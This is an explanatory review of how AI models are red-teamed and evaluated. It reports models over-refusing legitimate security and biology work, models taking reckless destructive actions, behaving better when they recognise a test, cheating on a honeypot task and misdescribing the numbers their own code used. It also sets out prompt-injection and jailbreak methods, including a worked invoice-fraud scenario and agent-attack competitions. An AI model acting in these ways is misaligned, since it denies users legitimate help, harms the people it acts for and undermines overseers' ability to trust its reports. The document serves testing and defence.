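Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. The average was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one Kimi user's score of 56 accounted for about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model materially helps novices. That may be true of the typical novice, but a catastrophe needs only one unusually successful person, and averages and medians tend to hide such people. The trial also had no group without AI, so nobody can tell how the person who scored 56 would have done with a search engine instead. Nobody checked whether that person's plan would work in a laboratory, which is a much harder test than a scoring guide.

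Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Anthropic's testers found that the more expertise people had, the more they got out of Mythos 5. In one exercise, six teams, each made up of a biologist and an AI specialist, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalists' teams beat all the plant-disease specialists' teams. This suggests that AI can make up for missing specialist knowledge, but six teams is a very small sample, and because every team had the model, the exercise doesn't measure uplift over working without it. In a separate trial, five teams drew up scenarios for a catastrophic biological attack. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, although every plan had critical gaps.

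Trials with experts are harder to run than trials with novices because fewer people can be recruited and, when the task is to invent something new, the organisers can't grade it against an established procedure. Anthropic's trial on new chemical agents compared seven chemists who could use the model with only three who couldn't.

### How a safeguard test works

The organisers of a safeguard test choose a set of forbidden requests, decide how much effort the attackers may spend, and define what counts as a harmful answer. The attackers then look for a jailbreak, ideally a universal one.

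Anthropic published a well-known test of safeguards in early 2025. It had protected one of its Claude models with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen what users send and what the model returns. It then offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get the model to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. In about two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded.

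That version of the classifiers was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power. Anthropic built a lighter one and tested it on 10,000 machine-written attacks. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing power used rose by 23.7%.

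Anthropic then opened a demonstration of the system to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight levels to beat. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. The total effort was similar to that of the first trial, but the first trial's clean result did not carry over to the version that was practical to use. Anthropic had changed the classifiers and the questions between the two trials, and the participants were different, so it's hard to know which change mattered most.

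FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 was an attempt to compare developers on the same test. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 360 forbidden requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half were plainly malicious. The other half were technical requests, reviewed by outside specialists and chosen because an innocent person would be unlikely to need the answers. Attackers often hide their intentions, and a safeguard that reacts only to obvious malice wouldn't stop those who do.

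The team collected 67 attack techniques, mostly from public sources. Some disguise a request as fiction or as a document to complete, some invoke false authority, and others encode the text. A program combined these at random into 1,000 jailbreaks, and an experienced red-teamer built another 500 by hand. Trying every jailbreak on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each one on eight requests in each area. Those that worked on at least half were tried on 24 new requests, and those that passed that round were tried on the full set of 72. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one area. This standard is looser than Anthropic's, under which a jailbreak that got answers to eight of the ten questions would have failed.

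An attack counted as a success only if three automated graders agreed that the answer was compliant, relevant and sufficiently detailed. To check the graders, people labelled 600 responses. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the published counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
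|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The cost of finding a working jailbreak depends mainly on how rare they are. When 63 in 1,000 work, an attacker picking at random would need about 16 tries on average. FAR.AI estimated the cost of those tries, correcting for jailbreaks that resemble one another. Where it found no working jailbreaks, it could estimate only a minimum cost, because a test of this size can miss rare ones.

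These prices are good for ranking the models but shouldn't be taken literally. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that they are based on an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. Someone starting from nothing would have to spend time or money building them, but someone with the expert's experience would hardly need to search, since 77% of the expert's jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 were universal.

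The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Timm and colleagues say these can be particularly effective against well-defended models, but were too expensive to run at this scale. The result for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore doesn't contradict the UK AI Security Institute, which by December 2025 had broken every system it tested. The institute measures how much working time it takes to break a model. According to Davies, that time rose from 10 minutes to seven hours for some models within six months. An attacker with a week to spare could still put in seven hours, but the extra time gives the company more opportunity to notice and ban the account.

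FAR.AI did not check whether the jailbroken answers were correct. Some earlier research found that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, which would offer some protection. Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't count on it.

### Counting refusals of legitimate requests

In some fields, a model that refuses too much makes people less safe. Cybersecurity is the clearest case because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers. For example, a security team runs a port scan to find open entry points to its network that it should close, and an attacker can run the same scan to find a way in.

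In September 2026 Scale AI, a company that sells red-teaming to AI developers, ran 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse on six models. Oathout and colleagues reported in November that the worst performer, an open-weight model, gave harmful and usable help on 44% of them. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. The researchers argue that an attacker who meets a refusal will turn to a more permissive model, while a developer who only wanted to know how port scanning works gets no answer.

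Scale's graders judge each request before they read the answer, since a dangerous answer makes a request look worse in hindsight. They then ask what the user would still have to do to cause harm. A working program leaves the user less to do than an explanation, because they only have to point it at a target instead of writing it themselves. The two judgements together determine how serious the failure is. A working scanner counts as a medium problem if the user wanted to check their own code, but as a critical one if the user named a target. The testers also write four versions of a request on the same topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises, a check that a model reacting only to alarming words would fail.

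Real models do react to such words. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), also at Scale, examined 2,390 legitimate requests from a student competition in defending computer networks. Models refused requests containing security-sensitive keywords 2.72 times as often as requests that meant the same thing in neutral language. Anthropic knowingly chose to have Fable 5 refuse some legitimate work, and expects to block penetration testing and red-teaming, among other activities, until it has better ways to give access only to people it can trust.

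Measuring both kinds of error also shows whether a safety improvement makes the model answer fewer harmless requests. During one stage of Beam's training, its refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% while its answers to harmless ones fell by 10.5%. The next stage partly reversed both changes. In Reflection AI's general safety test, the finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests but answered only 81.5% of harmless ones. On biology alone, it answered 97.2% of harmless requests.

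Fable 5's perfect biology score on the FAR.AI leaderboard needs the same scrutiny. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and passed to a less capable model, including questions from people who wanted to understand a lab result or a symptom. FAR.AI tested this version in mid-July, when it also turned away many students and doctors. An update on August 7 reduced such diversions by about 85%, though professional work in areas such as virology and drug development remained blocked. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but FAR.AI would have to repeat its test to find out whether the model is as hard to jailbreak as it was in July.

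## How are products, agents and the model's own conduct tested?

Most tests of capabilities and safeguards ask a model a question and judge the answer. But the model is only one part of the product customers use. An agent, for example, is a model connected to software that lets it take actions such as searching files, sending emails or paying bills. It may have a memory that keeps notes between sessions, and it has the permissions its user or employer has granted. Testing the model alone won't reveal that an agent can open more folders than its job requires, or that it can save an attacker's instruction to memory and follow it a week later.

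The ordinary software around a model adds flaws of its own. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who reconstructed encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot using the lengths of the pieces of text sent over the network. The attack didn't exploit a weakness in the model, so safety training couldn't have prevented it.

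Testing a model without the rest of the product can also make the product look worse than it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without the additional safeguards Anthropic applies in production. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This result is useful to people training the next model, but customers can't tell from it how often an attacker would succeed against the finished product.

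### A prompt injection, step by step

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to prepare payments for a folder of invoices. One invoice comes from an attacker, who has added text saying that a regular supplier has a new bank account. A person would probably overlook this text, but the agent treats it as an instruction, changes the account number in the company's records and queues the payment. It then reports that all the invoices are ready. The manager approves the batch, and the money goes to the attacker.

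This can happen because language models struggle to distinguish their user's instructions from the other text they read. The company had several chances to stop the attack:

| Point in the attack | What could stop it | Why that might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice arrives | A filter that looks for hidden instructions | The attacker can make them look like ordinary business text |
| The agent reads the invoice | Training the model to rank its user's instructions above anything in a document | The model may not follow the ranking every time |
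| The agent changes the account number | Permission to read supplier records but not edit them | Some jobs require editing |
| The agent queues the payment | Ordinary software that holds payments to new accounts until someone phones the supplier | Busy staff may skip the call |
| The agent reports back | A log of its actions, which a person or program checks | Logs are long, and the agent's summary may omit the change |

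The filter works only if it recognises the attack, and the training works only if it makes the model ignore the attack. Restricted permissions and the hold on payments work even when the attacker controls everything the agent does, so they are probably the better use of effort. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted material could produce any output and will reveal any private information in that material.

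A red team can act on this advice by skipping the injection and telling the agent directly to pay the wrong account, then checking whether the rest of the product prevents the payment. This is quicker than searching for an injection that works, and the result stays valid when someone discovers a new one.

### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations. It describes each finding by five things: the system under test, the actor the testers imitate, the tactics and techniques they use, the weakness that makes the attack possible, and the impact. Where it can, the team takes the names of techniques from public catalogues that many security teams already use, run by the US non-profit MITRE.

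In the invoice example, the system is the agent together with the records and payments it can reach, the actor is a fraudster, and the technique is prompt injection. The weaknesses are that the model confuses data with instructions and that the agent has unnecessary permission to edit records. The impact is stolen money. Writing all this down makes it harder to overlook the second weakness after finding the first.

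The team plans its tests by first considering what damage a product could do where people will use it, and then looking for ways to cause that damage. The same model may help one customer write stories and another summarise patient records, a task in which mistakes and leaks matter far more.

In one case, the team examined an application that used generative AI to process videos. They scanned the services behind it and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. An attacker who uploaded a specially prepared file might have reached internal resources and gained further privileges. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. This was a well-known kind of software flaw, and testers who only typed prompts would probably have missed it.

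The team also found that simple attacks often work at least as well as sophisticated ones. Many researchers use a model's internal parameters to calculate the most effective input, but this takes a lot of computing power and access that most commercial products don't allow. Microsoft's testers had more success with handwritten prompts and with combining several weaknesses in one product. One model that could read images usually refused illegal requests typed as text, but often complied when the request was in a picture.

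Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect anyone to make these systems completely secure. They recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair to make attacks more expensive. They compare prompt injection to the buffer overflow, a memory error that was a major problem in the early 2000s and that engineers have since largely contained but not eliminated. The comparison may prove optimistic, since a model's tendency to follow instructions is also what makes it useful. The five published cases are good evidence that such flaws exist in real products, but Microsoft chose them to illustrate its lessons, so they don't show how common each flaw is.

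### Is AI red-teaming a branch of cybersecurity?

The video case supports the proposal by Sinha and colleagues to make AI red-teaming a branch of cyber red-teaming. They point out that safe components can be dangerous in combination, and that good controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts. Security teams have decades of practice at testing such combinations. Before a test, they agree on rules of engagement, which set out what the testers may attack, which adversary they are imitating and what legal protection they have. They have also adapted to the internet, cloud computing and internet-connected devices, so they could probably adapt to AI.

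This is persuasive for agents and other products with access to valuable data, but less so for harms that involve no attacker. For example, Microsoft's team tested how a chatbot responds to people who are grieving or considering self-harm, and whether an image generator draws bosses as men and secretaries as women. The team's scheme can include such cases because the actor may be an ordinary user. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user comes across it by accident than when an attacker extracts it on purpose.

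But the testing differs from security testing. A security team needs only one working route into a bank to show that the bank has a problem. One picture of a male boss doesn't show that a model is biased, so Microsoft's testers generated 50 images from each prompt and labelled them by hand. Someone then has to decide what mix of men and women would be acceptable, which isn't a security question. The team is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to write its guidelines on users in distress.

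Sinha and colleagues accept part of this objection. They acknowledge that security red teams have traditionally focused on harm to organisations, and recommend bringing in psychologists or sociologists when a test covers psychological harm. They also say that an agent acting against its developers' intentions doesn't fit the usual threat models, because the software itself is the adversary. They see the closest parallel in the insider threat, such as an employee who abuses their access. The comparison helps in deciding what an agent should be allowed to access, though an employee's motives are easier to guess.

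A harder problem for their proposal is how a combined team would set its priorities. They advise red teams to target the highest risks, judged partly by how likely someone is to exploit each flaw. A chatbot can give a grieving user bad advice without anyone exploiting it, so a team that followed this rule strictly might never test for that. Security teams are well placed to lead the testing of agents, but someone else should help decide how much time goes to harms without an attacker.

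### The 2025 competition to attack agents

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held a public competition from March 8 to April 6, 2025, which *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes as the largest of its kind to date. Participants attacked agents built on 22 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers, without knowing which model was which. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with a job for the agent, simulated tools and a rule that participants tried to make it break. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and participants tried to see another patient's records. In another, a shopping assistant was told in its instructions that its user was 14, and participants tried to make it buy a gun.

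New scenarios came out each week, and the prizes totalled $171,800. Automated judges assessed the attacks first, and participants could appeal to human experts. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of behaviour the organisers targeted.

The attackers could type to the agent directly or hide instructions in material that it would read, and hidden instructions worked far better:

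| What the attacker wanted from the agent | Success when typed directly | Success when hidden in material |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| A forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Adoption of a harmful goal | 7.0% | No figure |
| All of these | 5.7% | 27.1% |

These are percentages of user sessions, and the overall figure is 12.7%. The success rate per attempt is only about 3.4%, so anyone quoting the results should specify which rate they mean. Typed and hidden attacks weren't compared in a controlled experiment, and some of the gap may come from differences between the scenarios or the people who tried them. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a model can resist attacks typed by its user fairly well but be easy to attack through a document.

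The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the competition. A single attempt per scenario produced violations in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100% for most of them. These attacks had already worked at least once, so an attacker starting from scratch would do worse, but real attackers can also reuse attacks that have worked for others.

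Reflection AI lists six rounds of a follow-up competition on prompt injection between late 2025 and August 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one of them, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. This time the attack usually had to stay hidden from the user as well. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

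Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn, because participants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew which action to trigger. A real attacker would usually have to guess. But attackers can easily send many emails, and even at a 0.5% success rate, 10,000 emails would produce about 50 successes.

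Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5, the strongest model, also transferred most widely, succeeding between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A company that tests its agent only with attacks that fooled weak models could therefore overestimate the agent's security. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models to resist attacks isn't enough, and that developers should also limit what agents can do and keep untrusted material from controlling their actions.

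Newer models may do better. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. The competitions used simulated tools, so they couldn't find flaws in real products' software. Reflection AI is co-sponsoring a three-week bug bounty, also run by Gray Swan, in which participants attack agents in the software that customers use.

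### Testing the model's own conduct

Conduct tests check whether an agent does damage when nobody is attacking it. Some contain a honeypot, a planted temptation such as an easy way to fake a good score. Developers also use other models to grade large numbers of transcripts, and interpretability tools to look for signs of what the model is representing internally.

In its own tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 behaved better than other developers' models and about as well as the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. But the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to do what a user wanted. Interpretability tools suggested that it recognised these actions as transgressions while carrying them out. If so, explaining the rules more clearly may not help much. Anthropic later raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after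 incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Mythos 5 also recognised tests at significant rates, and it didn't always mention this in its written reasoning. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in actual use, so a clean result is weak evidence of good conduct. It could also behave worse, for instance if it takes an outlandish scenario for a game in which nobody gets hurt. In October 2025, Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios meant to tempt it into blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. In its report, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic explained that the model had often said it was being tested, and had probably recognised this in many of the other cases without saying so.

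Models are recognising tests more often. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's graders judged that awareness of being tested had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts from its automated audit, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers don't know which way to adjust the results.

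One way to find out is to run the same task with and without a clue that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a honeypot and Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the clue, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The 34% may also underestimate how often the model would cheat in a similar situation at work, because it may have recognised the test in some runs without the extra sentence.

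Reading the transcripts didn't settle what had happened either. In other tests, Fable 5.2's explanations looked so honest that peralice at first suspected the automated graders had reported cheating by mistake. Peralice then found that the model had claimed to use different numbers from the ones in its code. To catch this kind of deception, testers need to check a model's work as well as its account of that work.

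## Who should do the testing: specialists, crowds or machines?

Testing needs both depth and breadth. Depth means enough expertise to pursue one danger and judge whether an answer is correct. For example, peralice had to be able to read code to catch Fable 5.2 misdescribing its own. Breadth means enough variety of people, languages and uses to find problems nobody thought of. In Singapore's exercise, extracting protected data with one plain question required someone who spoke Khmer but no technical skill.

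Capability tests mostly need specialists, because a layperson can't tell a working recipe from one that only looks plausible. Product tests need security engineers. Exploratory and participatory tests need a wide range of people. Safeguard tests need skilled attackers to find jailbreaks, people to try them in languages the attackers don't speak, and specialists to judge the answers. In conduct tests, models can sort the transcripts, but people should check the worrying ones.

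In 2024, Feffer and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming exercises and found three kinds of team: handpicked experts, crowds and language models. They concluded that the choice of team biases the findings.

### What Anthropic's crowd found in 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one of Anthropic's early crowds in unusual detail. Anthropic recruited 324 people in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and told them to "make the AI behave badly". After each message, a worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, without being given a definition of harm. After the conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

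The 38,961 attacks Anthropic collected still show how a crowd behaves, although the models are long obsolete. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Anthropic paid most workers per set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some workers reused a template that asked for an insult about one group after another. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, the most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech, violence, unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying.

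Crowds with little time tend to concentrate on harms like these because they are easy to produce and recognise. A worker can get a slur in one message and know at once that the attack worked. Testing whether a model gives subtly wrong advice about mixing medicines could take an hour and turn up nothing, and the worker might not recognise a wrong answer. The crowd did try some surprising attacks, including a small group of clever attempts to elicit misinformation. But Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to get harmful computer code, although the models had been trained partly on code. Anthropic's staff also knew of successful kinds of attack that the crowd hadn't tried.

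The crowd was also poor at judging results. Three reviewers re-rated each conversation in the sample. Agreement among them and the original attackers was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised this only to 0.49. Some workers had asked for instructions for making bombs or drugs, and Anthropic didn't know whether those workers could tell if the answers were right.

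### How DEF CON compares with real complaints

The organisers of the 2023 DEF CON event removed enough technical barriers for complete novices, even children, to take part alongside security consultants and doctoral students. Gillespie and colleagues say the event showed that organisers can gather a more diverse group than most companies have on their own red teams.

But a diverse crowd doesn't necessarily produce varied tests. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, compared conversations from Anthropic's crowd, DEF CON and its own exercise, along with conversations that ordinary users of a chatbot had flagged because it behaved badly. An algorithm sorted up to 4,000 conversations from each source into 20 topics. The table gives the share of each source's conversations in six of those topics, calculated from the published counts.

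| Topic | Anthropic's crowd | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Refusals and how AI is trained | 3% | 18% | 1% | 11% |
| Personal and financial data, celebrities | 3% | 13% | Under 1% | 1% |
| Gender and race bias, women | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | Under 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Image analysis and software | Under 1% | Under 1% | None | 13% |

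The last two topics make up 44% of what users flagged, but no more than 1.3% of any exercise. Some of this gap arises because the testers in STAR couldn't upload files, the models differed, and a user may flag an answer because it is useless rather than harmful. Even so, people told to attack a chatbot are evidently a poor guide to what goes wrong when people use one for ordinary tasks, such as working on a spreadsheet.

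Anthropic and DEF CON both gave their testers fairly open instructions, and the two groups clustered around different subjects. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions don't produce broader coverage than detailed ones. Their own instructions were detailed, so their testers also clustered, but mostly around the subjects the team had chosen.

### Matching testers to the people concerned

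In STAR, a program gave each tester instructions assembled from randomly picked parts, which specified a rule to break, how aggressive to be and what kind of use to imitate. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target by race, gender or both. In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations. The method spread the attacks fairly evenly across groups and showed that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about some combinations of race and gender, particularly some groups of women of colour, than about others. A team that looked at race and gender separately could have missed this.

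Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether it helps to match people to the group under attack. Raters from that group judged that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases. For other raters, the figure was 39% in the paper's tables but 30% in its main text. The difference was clear for hate speech (50% versus 41%) but not for stereotypes (44% versus 41%).

Choosing attackers from the targeted group made no clear difference. Testers who belonged to the group got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts, and other testers did so in 29%. A company with limited money should therefore probably spend it on recruiting members of the group to judge the chatbot's answers. This evidence comes from one model, tested in English by US residents, and a tester's background may well matter more in other languages or countries.

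Raters from the group more often objected to indirect references and supposedly flattering stereotypes, while other raters seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's bigotry. Hiring only one set of raters would miss some of what the other noticed.

### Why specialists share blind spots

Experts have more time and access than a crowd, so they can pursue complicated risks that a crowd might leave untested. Testers have little alternative to experts when the risk is biological weapons, since a volunteer can't tell whether a laboratory procedure leaves out a vital step. Anthropic used specialists to test Claude 2 for national security risks but considered the details too sensitive to publish, so outsiders can't compare what these experts found with what a crowd would have found.

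Expert teams can overlook risks because their members tend to resemble one another. Companies choose experts in the dangers they already have in mind, and people trained in the same field learn to worry about the same things. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts, but according to Gillespie and colleagues they came mainly from cybersecurity and "trust and safety", the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. Gillespie and colleagues also note that early social media companies asked their own engineers what was harmful and often underestimated the harm to women and minorities.

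Experts can make the same mistake as one another, even within their own field. For Active Site's laboratory trial, specialists and forecasters predicted that about five times as many of the novices with AI would finish as actually did. In Anthropic's crop disease exercise, two teams with generalist biologists beat every team with a plant-disease specialist. This evidence is limited, but it supports mixing disciplines within an expert team and letting someone from outside the field choose some of the questions.

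### People against machines

A language model can write attacks continuously, and the evidence on whether it writes them better than people do has changed quickly.

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 online challenges run by their company, Dreadnode. Users who automated at least part of their attack solved a challenge 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. But users chose their own method, and those who can write an attack program are probably more skilled. Dreadnode also classed sessions of ten requests or fewer as manual, so many people who gave up quickly would have lowered the manual group's success rate. On some of the more creative challenges, people who succeeded by hand were about five times as fast as those who succeeded with automation.

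*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) made a fairer comparison by giving the same 29 prompt injection tasks to a search program and to participants in a public competition. At least one person succeeded at every task, while the program succeeded at 69% with up to 800 tries per task. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded at 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. Hundreds of people could try each task while the program got a single run, so much of the crowd's advantage may have come from having many independent starts.

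By mid-2026, OpenAI had a machine that beat people at this kind of work. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacking model against a varied group of defending models. The attacker was rewarded when a valid prompt injection worked, and a defender was rewarded for resisting it and finishing its original task. As each side improved, the other needed new attacks or defences. The attacker could also test a draft on the target and revise it based on the target's response. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for some of its largest training runs of the same type.

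The researchers then tried GPT-Red on scenarios from the late-2025 competition in which 464 people had attacked agents. An ordinary model, GPT-5.5, roughly matched the contestants when it could write only one attack. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either. Nasr and colleagues warn that such contests are hard to score, because a program can make many more attempts than a person in the same time, and the winner may depend on whether the scoring counts attempts, hours or money. But for a company that wants to find as many working injections as possible, GPT-Red's lead matters more than the scoring method.

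### What machines still miss

GPT-Red's task is narrow. It receives a goal, such as leaking simulated private data, and can usually alter one search result or a few files that the target will read. A program can often check whether the data leaked. Such checks reveal little about harms that nobody has defined yet, or about whether a reply would humiliate a grieving user. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, automation widened coverage but lacked the grasp of context and the ethical reasoning needed to identify real-world harms. It proposes giving some auditing tasks to machines, having people and machines share others, and reserving the rest for people.

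A person also still decides what the machine tests for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave one attacking model 45 versions of its instructions, adapted from five real exercises with human testers. They kept the attack method the same and ran 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models. Attacks succeeded more often when the description of the risk was very general or very specific than when it was in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they included an explicit definition of it.

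These results measure how often attacks worked, and a test can have a high success rate on one kind of harm while missing many others. They also don't show that people would react to the wording in the same way. But they do undermine the idea that automation makes a test neutral. Feffer, Qian and colleagues argue that anyone who reports results should also publish the instructions, because readers need them to interpret the results.

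It is less clear whether machines still lack people's inventiveness. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that people often overlook effective inputs that look like nonsense, while automated methods had missed several strategies that people found. Nasr and colleagues likewise noticed nothing completely new in their program's attacks. Nine months later, Wallace and colleagues reported that GPT-Red discovers novel strategies, so this gap may be closing.

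Combining attack ideas from people and machines has worked at least slightly better than using either alone. In *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), an automated tester succeeded 82% of the time with both, 78% with only the machine-made ideas and 75% with only the human ones.

### Microsoft's outside alliance

On July 27, 2026, Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* explains that finding many of the most serious failures requires specialist knowledge, languages or regional understanding that no single internal team can fully supply. One part of the alliance funds 18 university laboratories on six continents. The other is a network of specialists and regional experts who can join Microsoft's tests directly.

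The gifts are unrestricted, so the laboratories don't owe Microsoft any particular result. They are also small. The University of Washington received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026), as did a group at New York University (NYU, 2026). If all 18 gifts were the same size, they would total $450,000, less than a quarter of what Active Site's single trial cost.

Unrestricted money supports research in general, and some of the laboratories are studying how AI can help defenders rather than how it fails. The network of specialists is closer to red-teaming and is more likely to find what Microsoft's own staff would miss. Its value will depend on how much access the specialists get and whether product teams act on their reports.

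### Inside and outside teams

Employees usually have the best access. They know how the model works, can test unfinished versions and can talk to the engineers who would fix any problems. They also have secure jobs. But Gillespie and colleagues point out that they may not be able to refuse an assignment, and that company norms or confidentiality agreements may stop them from raising concerns publicly.

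Outsiders are freer to criticise, but how freely they do so depends on what they stand to lose. A testing firm may want the company's business next year. Some invited experts receive prestige, free use of the model or a chance of a job instead of money, so they also have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Their contracts may also limit what they can publish. Volunteers at a public event have the least to lose, but they also have the least time and access.

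Testers may be unable to get anything changed, whether they are employees or outsiders. Singh and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and observations of three public events, and found that organisers asked the public to test systems that companies had already built but gave them no direct say in systems still in development. The researchers ask whether the public is there to be protected or to be used as a resource.

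A company therefore has good reason to use both its own staff and outsiders. Staff can test continually and follow a flaw until it is fixed. Outsiders should handle the questions where the company would profit from a particular answer, such as whether a model is safe enough to sell. They will achieve more if someone inside the company has the authority to delay a release and has to reply to their findings.

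### Pay, distress and whose values count

The way organisers pay testers affects what the testers find. In 2022 Anthropic paid $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations on Mechanical Turk. It calculated that this came to at least California's minimum wage, then $15 an hour, but paying per set still rewarded haste. STAR's organisers paid by the hour, at or above the local living wage, so that nobody had a reason to rush. They paid for 3,236 hours, split almost equally between attacking and judging. Companies increasingly give this work to contractors, often overseas, where Gillespie and colleagues expect labour protections to be harder to enforce.

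Much of the material red-teamers handle is unpleasant. Gillespie and colleagues compare them with content moderators, who remove violent, sexual and hateful posts from social media. Companies neglected moderators' well-being for years, and red-teamers deal with very similar subjects.

Anthropic warned its crowd workers in advance, encouraged them to choose topics they could tolerate, let reviewers preview a conversation before deciding whether to read it, and set up a group chat for reviewers. Most people reported enjoying the work, and few reported strong negative feelings. That is encouraging, but the survey of reviewers was optional, and people who hated the task could leave more freely than an employee whose job is to test for child abuse material.

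Matching raters to the groups concerned makes this problem worse, because they have to read abuse aimed at their own group. STAR's organisers built in rest breaks and ways to opt out. Machines can reduce the exposure, for example by producing more variations of an attack that a person has already understood.

Even when testers are paid and protected, someone has to decide whose values define harm. Anthropic left this to individual workers, who often disagreed. Google DeepMind gave its raters rules from a company policy, but they still disagreed about what the rules meant, for instance whether a short story containing a stereotype "promotes" it. When two raters' judgments differed widely, a third person read their reasons and added an opinion, and the researchers kept all three. This is better than a majority vote, which can hide the view of the only rater a remark insults. But the raters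 could only interpret rules that the company had written.

### One budget, two purposes

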